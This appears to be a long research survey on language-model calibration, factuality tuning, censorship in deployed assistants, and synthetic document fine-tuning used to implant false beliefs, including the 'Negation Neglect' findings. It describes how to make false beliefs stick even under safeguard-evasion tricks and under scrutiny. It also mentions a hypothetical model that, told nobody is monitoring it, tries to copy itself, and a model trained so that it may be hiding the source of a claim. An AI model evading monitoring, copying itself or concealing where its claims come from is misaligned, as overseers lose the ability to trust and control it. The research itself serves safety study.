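Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it, regardless of the facts. They showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high".

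Asking for a percentage didn't fix the calibration of the tuned models either. Qwen3 30B had an error of 68 points in the chat format when the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn. A model that claimed 100% for every option would have an error of 75 points, because only one option in four is right. The base version's error was 40 points, so the question was difficult even before tuning, and tuning made the answers worse.

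Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One retrains the reward model to score a high rating above a low one on preferred answers and below it on rejected answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during training:

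r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stated confidence adds a bonus when the answer scores above average and a penalty when it scores below. Both remedies reduced calibration error in the experiments. However, rewarding honest confidence requires a curve that peaks at the right value of s. This adjustment is linear in s, so a model that expects its answer to score even slightly above average would earn the most by claiming 100%.

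### A reward that makes honesty optimal

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that forecasters have used since the 1950s. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and an admission of ignorance earns as little as a mistake. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a penalty:

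reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise. The average is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes any difference between q and p, so the best report is q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, 0.27 if it reports 90% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

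The same expression shows that the reward doesn't encourage evasion. An honest model earns p², which increases with p, so it should still choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this weakness.

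Not every proper scoring rule would do. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an honest model would earn an average of

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong and −0.19 for one with an even chance. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and disown it than to make a reasonable attempt. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works whenever the penalty is bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

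In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions had no certain answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
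|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 percentage points, the same error it would have if it always claimed to be certain. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error on the training task was still lower than the base model's, because its accuracy had risen closer to its confidence. On other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error increased.

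The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. To check whether the instruction to analyse uncertainty before rating it could explain the improvement in calibration, Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model trained only for correctness. Its error fell only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

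An error of 21 points on other tasks is still large, and the model's confidences on those tasks weren't always coherent. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question across repeated attempts, its confidences in them should have added up to no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on the training task but exceeded it on other tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also reports that existing methods for improving calibration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, so the loss of accuracy may not be as small for every model as Damani and colleagues found.

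Another approach needs no labels. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) ranks a model's answers by how much more probable each chosen token was than the alternatives, and uses this ranking as the reward. It reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests with no loss of accuracy. But rewarding a model for its own confidence can't correct a false belief it holds confidently, and might entrench it.

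### Calibrating a model and changing one belief

A developer can improve a model's calibration without changing any of its factual beliefs. A model that learns to state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but it still gives the same answers, including the false ones. Damani and colleagues achieved confidence estimates that better distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but even these reflect how often the model is right on questions of a certain kind.

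A developer can change a model's confidence in one fact without visibly affecting its calibration. Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, and an edit raises the model's confidence in one of them from 10% to 90%. The expected calibration error changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, whether the claim is true or false. A good calibration score is therefore no evidence that the model has the right confidence in the edited claim.

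The Brier reward can't easily set that confidence either. It works because the model answers many questions, gets some right and some wrong, and learns to report the proportion it gets right. A single claim has one label. If the label is always "true", the reward is highest at 100% confidence, and if it is always "false", at 0%. To train a confidence of 70%, the developer would have to label the claim true in 70% of the examples and false in the rest. The model would then learn a number the developer had picked, which might not match the evidence.

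### Tuning for accuracy

Preference tuning can also reward accuracy directly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked a model's answers by how factual they were, without human labels, and trained Llama 2 on the rankings with DPO. Some rankings came from checking claims against retrieved documents, and others used no outside source. On topics absent from the training data, a larger share of the model's claims was correct than after ordinary RLHF.

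The improvement on new topics can't have come from learning new facts about them, because rankings of answers about one set of people don't teach a model when someone else was born. The model must have become better at choosing claims that its existing knowledge supported, or at leaving out doubtful ones.

Teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning is difficult and can make it less accurate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training questions whose answers a model didn't already know. The model learned these answers much more slowly than answers that fitted its existing knowledge. Once it had learned them, its tendency to make up facts increased in proportion to their number. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that, even among facts included in pretraining, fine-tuning on well-known ones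 made a model more accurate, while fine-tuning on obscure ones made it miss questions it could otherwise have answered.

One possible reason is that the model learns to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. Another is that the new answers spread too far. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that names a model had just learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Direct edits cause similar damage to neighbouring facts.

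*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests whether a model's internal estimate of what is true can help select its training text. The researchers had three models with about seven billion parameters write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split each text into single claims, then kept either the claims that a reference document supported or those that a truth probe labelled as true. They fine-tuned each model on the remaining claims and compared this with fine-tuning on the reference documents. All versions used the same number of claims per text.

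These are the results for biographies by Mistral 7B:

| Training text | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference documents | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, claims supported by documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

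The text filtered by the probe contained more errors than the text filtered by documents, but training on it produced the more accurate model. Training on true but unfamiliar material could even make a model less accurate. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned on real plot summaries, the share of correct claims in its own summaries fell from 47% to 26%.

The tuned models also became much less informative. Before tuning, a Mistral biography contains about 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones. After the best tuning, it contains about eight correct claims and two or three wrong ones, when the model does not refuse to write it. About half the gain in accuracy also appeared when the researchers kept claims at random, so much of the gain comes from writing less. The probe had a real but small advantage over the documents in most cases, and no advantage for Llama 2's plot summaries.

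The probe is also an imperfect record of what a model believes. For Llama 2, it rejected every claim in the reference biographies, which can't be right. The researchers trained it on labels derived from documents, so it also contains some outside information about the truth. Still, the results suggest that a model's activations distinguish true claims from false ones better than its writing does. If so, tuning for accuracy can narrow the gap between what a model represents and what it writes, but it can't supply facts that the model lacks. The researchers acknowledge that their method would at best teach a model to refuse when it has no knowledge of a subject.

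### Facts that deployed models avoid

Deployed assistants also refuse or evade questions about politically sensitive facts. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They looked for hard censorship (refusals, error messages and canned denials) and soft censorship (answers that omit or play down important information). They found widespread censorship, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's home country. A model usually showed one kind or the other, rarely both at once.

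None of this behaviour shows that the model has lost the fact. A model that refuses to answer makes no claim about the subject, and one that leaves a fact out of its answer may still represent it. A denial contradicts the fact, but the cake example shows how a reward can lead a model to make false statements without any evidence against the truth. Some of the behaviour may not come from the weights, because a separate program that screens questions and answers can also produce an error message.

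*R1dacted* (2025) tries to separate one company's choices from those of the whole industry. It compares R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with reference models that include OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. It counts a refusal as global censorship if all the models refuse the topic, and as local censorship if only R1 does. This is a sensible way to study R1, but the reference models named here all come from American companies, and a topic that they avoid and R1 discusses would fall into neither category. A fair comparison of countries would have to repeat the test with each company's model as the target.

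Reasoning models show more directly whether a fact survives training, because they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning with the final answer in DeepSeek's responses to sensitive questions, to identify content that the answer omits or overemphasises. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, training can't have erased it, because the model retrieved it and then left it out.

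Missing reasoning makes it harder to infer that a model still represents a disputed fact. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) studied smaller versions of R1 built on Qwen 2.5. Two of them skipped their reasoning on at least 60% of sensitive questions but rarely on others. Nearly all their refusals of sensitive questions came without reasoning, but so did many answers that weren't refusals. A model must recognise the subject to treat these questions so differently. It could do that from a name or a date alone, even if it no longer represents the disputed fact.

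Outsiders also rarely know how a company produced the behaviour. If it removed the relevant documents before pretraining, the model may never have learned the fact, which would partly explain its evasive answers. If it trained the model to refuse or deny afterwards, the fact probably remains in some form. Access to the base version would help distinguish these cases, because if the base model states a fact that the tuned model denies, that fact must have been available when tuning began.

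## Training on documents that assert a fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches a model a claim the way it learned its other facts, by training it to predict text. Unlike a direct weight edit, SDF uses thousands of documents that spell out many of the claim's consequences.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) is the first report on the method. The researchers could implant all but the most implausible claims, and they tested two uses. Models trained on false information about dangerous subjects almost always gave it instead of what they had known before, even when the researchers used tricks to get past their safeguards. Implanted beliefs could also lead a model with harmful goals to take actions that researchers could detect.

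Wang and colleagues tested belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model compares a true account with a false one. But an unmodified model with the false claim in its system prompt also did well on the multiple-choice questions, so good scores on those are weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues later developed the method further and tested it much harder.

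### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts with what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. In the one for the cake claim, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description also gives reasons and consequences, which a bare edit request leaves unspecified. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, either the length of the Earth's year would change or something else would have to keep it the same. The researchers can specify which in the universe context.

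A language model then writes the documents in stages. It lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them in full, then criticises and revises them. A typical document has about 500 tokens, so 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens. Generating 40,000 with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80 per claim.

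Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The model can then learn that text after the marker, rather than text in general, tends to be about cakes. They leave the marker out of the loss so the model doesn't learn to write it. They train an assistant model on the mixture using rank-64 LoRA and the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

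### Twenty-four claims and three methods

In their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible they should be to an unedited model.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training text |
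| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Basic knowledge |

The egregious class includes claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law, that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall, and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The claims about events after the cutoff are hardly edits, because the real events were surprising and the unedited model often assigned the false versions a higher probability. The published list even includes the shootings of Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened.

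The researchers compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single sentences and rewrote each as an edit that replaces one object with another.

Many of these sentences were poorly suited to AlphaEdit. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the state, year and topic causes another problem. AlphaEdit takes its key from the hidden state at the subject's last token, which also contains information about the preceding words. The longer the introduction, the more the edit attaches to that wording instead of to the subject. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each sentence did not reliably help.

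### Whether the model uses the claim

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to find out whether a model applies a claim when nobody states it. Downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, happen to depend on the claim. Causal implication questions, such as one about bakery safety rules, test a direct consequence of it. Fermi estimates, such as one of a maintenance budget, are rough calculations of a quantity several steps away from the claim. In an example they published, the model trained on the cake documents used 450°F in its estimate.

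Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer matched the false account or the true one. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers and defined the belief rate as the share of the rest that matched the false account. If 30 of 100 answers use the false 450°F, 10 use the true 350°F, and 60 are judged ambiguous because they mention no temperature, the belief rate is 75%, although only 30% of all the answers used the false temperature.

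The instructions to the judge also differed between tests. In a Fermi estimate, the judge counted an answer that mentioned neither temperature as ambiguous. In a causal-implication question, it generally counted such an answer as agreeing with the truth, so the same 100 answers would give a belief rate of 30%. Belief rates can therefore be compared between methods on the same test, but not between different tests.

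SDF and prompting both produced high belief rates in downstream tasks for all but the egregious claims, and both affected the models' estimates and their answers about the claims' consequences. AlphaEdit mostly failed on all three tests. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci numbers. When a user asked whether finance students should take more psychology or more quantitative courses, the SDF model recommended psychology and cited the invented research from the universe context. The AlphaEdit model weighed both options without mentioning that research.

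The prompted model gave almost the same answer as the SDF model, including the same invented research. Using a claim in a new context is therefore necessary but not sufficient for belief, because a model can also do this with an assumption it has accepted for one conversation.

### Scrutiny, critique and debate

SDF models kept their beliefs under challenge more often than prompted models did. In one test, the system prompt included the statement "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely lowered the belief rate of SDF models but substantially lowered that of prompted models. SDF models also gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all their training documents were in English.

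In another test, Slocum and colleagues showed each model a passage that agreed with the implanted claim and asked it to identify what was false. In the published example, the passage said that Kansas voters had passed the abortion amendment, which they had actually rejected. The prompted model identified the error and said that 59% had voted against. The SDF model raised a confused objection about the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. SDF models usually missed the falsehood, except when the implanted claim was among the least plausible.

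A model trained on documents asserting a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, and the training even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Yet the model could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had learned a new way to answer physics questions but kept enough of its old knowledge to recognise the error. The model did not act on the claim consistently, so under the working definition it did not believe it.

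In a harder version of the comparison, models saw the complete true and false accounts side by side and had to choose the more likely one. Neither SDF nor prompting produced high belief rates for egregious claims. Adding the claim to an SDF model's system prompt lowered those rates, perhaps because it drew attention to the claim.

In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade the edited model that the claim was false. For the cake claim, it might ask how the middle of a cake could cook before the outside burned. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and often tried to convince Claude with details from the universe context.

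However, the challenger's arguments were sometimes weak. In the published debate about Kansas, it argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects, but never mentioned that voters had in fact rejected the amendment. Keeping a claim through that debate shows that a model can withstand vague pressure, but not that it can withstand evidence against the claim.

Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when Slocum and colleagues made it appear, within a conversation, that the model had searched the web and found the complete true account. But for most kinds of claim, a search result with the false account moved the unedited model about as far towards the false claim. Implanted beliefs therefore seem about as easy to overturn with a web page as ordinary ones. That counts in favour of their depth, but it also means that an edited model with web access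 could lose the belief in any conversation where it looks the subject up.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

If capable models can work out the truth again, more time to think should weaken an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers. They implanted six claims, two from each class except events after the cutoff, and told the model to think critically about its knowledge and look for contradictions. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

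- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They described increasingly rigorous kinds of analysis for the model to follow.
- They told it to think aloud for periods from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens, cutting it off or preventing it from stopping.

None of these consistently reduced belief. In the published example for the cake claim, one of the six, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across all six claims, the model switched between the true and false answers while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on more plausible ones.

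The experiment has two important limits. First, the researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words, because the model only repeated itself beyond that. They suspect that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs, which could change. The second and more important limit is the choice of claims. The six tested did not include the inverse cube law, which a model could refute with a short calculation from the length of Mars's year. A model can't work out how Kansas voted by reasoning alone. The result therefore shows that reflection alone doesn't bring back the old belief, but it doesn't test the case where reasoning should help most.

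Training on documents that assert a claim worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, belief stayed near the maximum on open questions and rose on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of accounts. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the method worked best on the largest and most capable model. These results contradict the prediction that more capable models resist false beliefs more strongly, but they extend only to GPT-4.1, and far more capable models now exist.

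Knowledge of the method could also make a model harder to edit. To test this, the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the report by Wang and colleagues, then implanted false claims as usual. The implanting worked as well as it did without the extra training. When prompted, the unedited Llama model also rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

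### What makes the training work

The variety of the training documents has the largest effect on how deep an edit goes. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, they trained models only on paraphrases of the universe context. These models did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the claim. An edit may therefore be shallow more because the training data was narrow than because the model is hard to edit.

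Documents also have to agree with the universe context and state the claim plainly. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the context, referred to the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the context and more direct about the claim helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

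The apparent credibility of the sources made no clear difference. Belief was about the same whether the documents named real, well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, by contrast, found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective in their documents about animals. They were trying to change a small model's values, so both findings may hold. A notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and false weakened only the egregious beliefs.

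The number of training documents matters more for implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues compared training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and found that belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Subtle claims and claims about events before the model's knowledge cutoff were already well established at 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious claims continued to strengthen with more.

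Training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents could replace training on more documents only for the more plausible claims. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that most code reviewers obey. Belief in this claim was 80% after training on 40,000 documents once each, but 50% after training on 2,000 documents 20 times each.

A claim's prior plausibility predicts much of how strongly the model believes it after training. The researchers measured plausibility by how much probability the unedited model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this measure explained about 60% of the variation in belief between the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. Developers can therefore estimate in advance which claims will be hard to implant, but only roughly, because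 the sample had just 24 claims.

Hase and colleagues used LoRA at rank 1 for edits that failed to spread, and the small size of the update could have been the cause. Slocum and colleagues found that rank 1 worked badly after one pass through their documents but well after ten, so a very small update can hold a belief if the training is long and varied enough. They also found that documents have no special advantage over conversations in changing beliefs. When they replaced the documents with invented conversations between a user and an assistant, training worked as well if the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation, and less well if it learned only the assistant's side.

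### One model for any claim in the prompt

Ordinary SDF needs a new set of documents and a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever claim appears in a special field of its system prompt. Each training document follows a system prompt that contains the claim the document supports, and the loss covers only the document. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model should treat a new claim in that field as something it already knows.

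They wrote about 10,000 false claims on 31 subjects, from chemistry to video games, and trained mainly Qwen3-8B. They also included documents with true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign that a claim was false. Ordinary conversations in which the field was empty or held an irrelevant claim taught the model when to ignore the field. The belief rate here is the share of answers that act on the claim without naming the prompt as its source.

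On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase between 100 and 10,000 claims added about ten percentage points. Part of this gain may come from longer training, because the researchers used 100 documents per claim, so the amount of text grew in proportion to the number of claims.

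A separate experiment suggests that variety mattered more. With 40 training claims, increasing the documents per claim from 1 to 500 raised the belief rate on new claims only from 0.21 to 0.32. The test claims in both experiments came from the same generator as the training claims, and belief rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model performed nearly as well as models trained with ordinary SDF on a single claim, except on claims about events after the cutoff. Ordinary SDF instills those claims most easily, but this model had no other information about the events and tended to attribute what it had to the prompt. In downstream tasks, it also mentioned the prompt much more often than ordinary SDF models did.

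Models trained with prompt-conditioned SDF kept their beliefs less often than models with ordinary SDF under two kinds of challenge. In the push-back test, a user asks about the claim, says that reliable sources contradict it, and then tells the model to correct itself. Other questions assume the truth, so the model has to contradict the user to hold on to the claim. For example, if the claim is that New York City is the capital of Canada and stands in the Himalayas, a user might ask about the best ferry routes for seeing its skyline. Under push-back, prompt-conditioned SDF did better than prompting the original model.

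Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the prompt. The model received a reward of 1 when it acted on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose and matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. But this reward is almost the same as the definition of the belief rate, so the model may only have learned to hide its source.

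The researchers acknowledge this problem, which is why they also examined the model's activations, and they found no sign that it treated the claims as false. The model's performance on the push-back test is somewhat better evidence than its belief rate on direct questions, because the reward didn't cover arguments over several turns. Reinforcement learning made the model more resistant to push-back but slightly reduced its belief rate on questions that presupposed the truth.

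### Belief and pretence

Under the working definition, the only difference between a model that believes a claim and one that is pretending to believe it is that, in some situations, the pretending model stops acting as if the claim is true. Researchers can test some of these situations but never all of them. A test helps distinguish the two models only if a model known to be pretending fails it.

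Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that each false claim was true. It scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, so neither type of question can distinguish belief from pretence. It did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas SDF models kept most of their beliefs under the same instruction.

They also wrote questions for which a false answer could cause real harm, assuming that a model that was only pretending to believe a claim would stop pretending rather than hurt someone. On subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model abandoned the falsehood much more often than the SDF models did. This test can mislead, because a pretending model may stay in character despite the harm, and a model that believes the claim may still give the safe answer because it has learned to avoid dangerous advice. Asking equally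 dangerous questions about facts the model certainly believes would show how high a real belief can score.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said that certain claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Standard SDF models assert their claims without such a prompt, which is good evidence that their training did something other than teach them to pretend.

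Pretence is hardest to rule out for beliefs about the model's own situation, which are the beliefs safety researchers most want to implant. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that nobody is monitoring it, and it then tries to copy itself to another computer. It may be acting on the belief, or it may be continuing a kind of story it recognises. Sutradhar and Roger put such claims in the prompt field and found no clear advantage over putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. They measured only whether the model's behaviour changed, and don't claim that it believed what it was told.

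Developing a method against a fixed set of tests creates a milder version of the problem that reinforcement learning caused. Slocum and colleagues improved their pipeline by trying variants on Llama 3 70B, which had the highest belief rates of the models they tested. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 without reasoning scored about 20% lower on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of accounts. Llama may be easier to edit, or the pipeline may suit Llama because the researchers used Llama's scores to choose it. They would also have selected a variant that worked by encouraging the model to feign belief, if these tests failed to detect the pretence.

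## Retracting a claim or setting a degree of confidence

The documents used in synthetic document fine-tuning present a claim as true, but many corrections require retracting a claim or changing the model's confidence in it. A developer may want a model to stop repeating a rumour even though nobody knows what happened, or to hold a disputed finding at 60% confidence instead of 95%. The obvious approach is to train on documents that label the claim as false or uncertain.

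Slocum and colleagues saw an early sign that this might fail. A notice calling their documents false weakened only the least plausible beliefs. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported a much larger set of tests and named the effect they found Negation Neglect.

### Warnings that training ignores

Mayne and colleagues made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences at the beginning and end of every document, warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim's documents and asked each copy 50 questions of four types, some designed to detect whether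 a model was only repeating the claim.

| Condition | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.5% |
| Trained on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Trained on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Trained on documents with warnings and the true account | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the rise in belief. When the researchers also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, belief rose to a similar level. They found the effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

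The model mostly rejects the claims when the same documents are in its prompt, so it can interpret the warnings, but training on the documents doesn't use this ability. Adding the true account, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief more than any warning did, although belief stayed high for the more plausible claims.

Denials worked when they were part of the claim's own sentence. The researchers wrote new documents that described two of the claims as myths, using sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." After training, belief was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim in open answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence, because training had linked the name to the word. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers excluded words about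 dentistry from the training loss. A developer trying to retract a rumour about a little-known person could create the same kind of link.

### Labels for fiction and low probability

Mayne and colleagues also tested four other qualifiers on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One labelled the story as fiction, and another gave the claim a 3% probability of being true. The average belief rate rose from 12% before training to above 97% afterwards in every version, even when a qualifier came both before and after each sentence about the claim.

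This is the most discouraging result for anyone who wants to set a model's confidence. If documents that describe a claim as 3% likely lead a model to assert it almost every time, we have little reason to expect documents that describe it as 60% likely to produce a confidence of 60%. The belief rate shows that the model dropped the qualification, but it doesn't measure the model's internal confidence, because it only counts answers that agree with the claim.

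All these qualifiers stood outside the sentence that made the claim. Denials inside the sentence worked, so wording such as "Sheeran almost certainly lost" might work too, but the researchers tested only outright denials in that position.

The effect also applies to behaviour. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned to behave badly from conversations that came with a warning never to behave that way, though not every model did.

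### Why the warnings fail

The training loss adds up over the tokens of a document, so the tokens of the warning train the model to write warnings, and the tokens of the story train it to write the story. A model can predict the story well by making the claim probable only after a warning or by making it probable everywhere. Both fit the training documents equally well, because the story never appears without a warning. When the denial is part of the sentence, the model has to predict "did not", so a model that has learned the claim as true predicts the wrong words and has a higher loss.

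If both solutions fit equally well, the loss alone can't explain why a model learns one rather than the other. Mayne and colleagues propose an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that training tends to reach that kind of solution even when others fit just as well.

They tested this with the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained the smaller Qwen model on documents full of warnings, together with 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the model before this training, so they denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still denying the claim in conversation. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, exactly as far as it did without the questions. In the second phase, they continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief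 in the eruption rose quickly.

A model can fit the documents without asserting the claim, since the losses were equal, but the relapse shows that this solution doesn't last. However, the 150 questions may have trained only what the model says in conversation. The model may have represented the eruption as true throughout, in which case the second phase just removed its tendency to deny it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't explained where the bias comes from.

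The same group avoided the effect in an informal test. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left that paragraph out of the loss, and trained the model on the full document as its reply. The model didn't take up the claim at all, presumably because it could predict the document from the paragraph without storing the claim in its weights.

Sutradhar and Roger's method, prompt-conditioned SDF, relies on the same principle. The claim in the prompt varied between documents and helped predict the text, so the model learned to base its assertions on the prompt. By contrast, the warnings were present throughout the Negation Neglect documents.

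### How pretraining might avoid the effect

Several readers of the Negation Neglect results objected, pointing out that models correctly identify Harry Potter as fictional even though they were trained on a great deal of text about him. If labels such as "fiction" had no effect during training, pretraining should have made models believe that wizards are real.

One reply is that pretraining data rarely relies on a label alone to mark a claim as false or fictional. Many texts directly describe Harry Potter as a character in a series of novels, and for most falsehoods, more texts give the true account. A model that predicted the falsehood everywhere would do badly on those texts. Mayne recalls an unpublished run that fits this explanation. When half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence itself, belief in the less plausible claims ended near zero.

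Another objection is that fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim may push the weights much harder than pretraining does, so a lower learning rate and a more varied mixture might let the warnings work. The researchers agree that this is worth testing. LoRA could also be causing the effect, since it might change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. The researchers got stable results at every LoRA rank they tried, up to 64, but they didn't train all the weights.

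The documents are also strange, since very few real texts contain repeated denials of what was just said. Models may never have had the chance to learn what such denials mean. The researchers made a small attempt to teach them this, with mixed to negative results.

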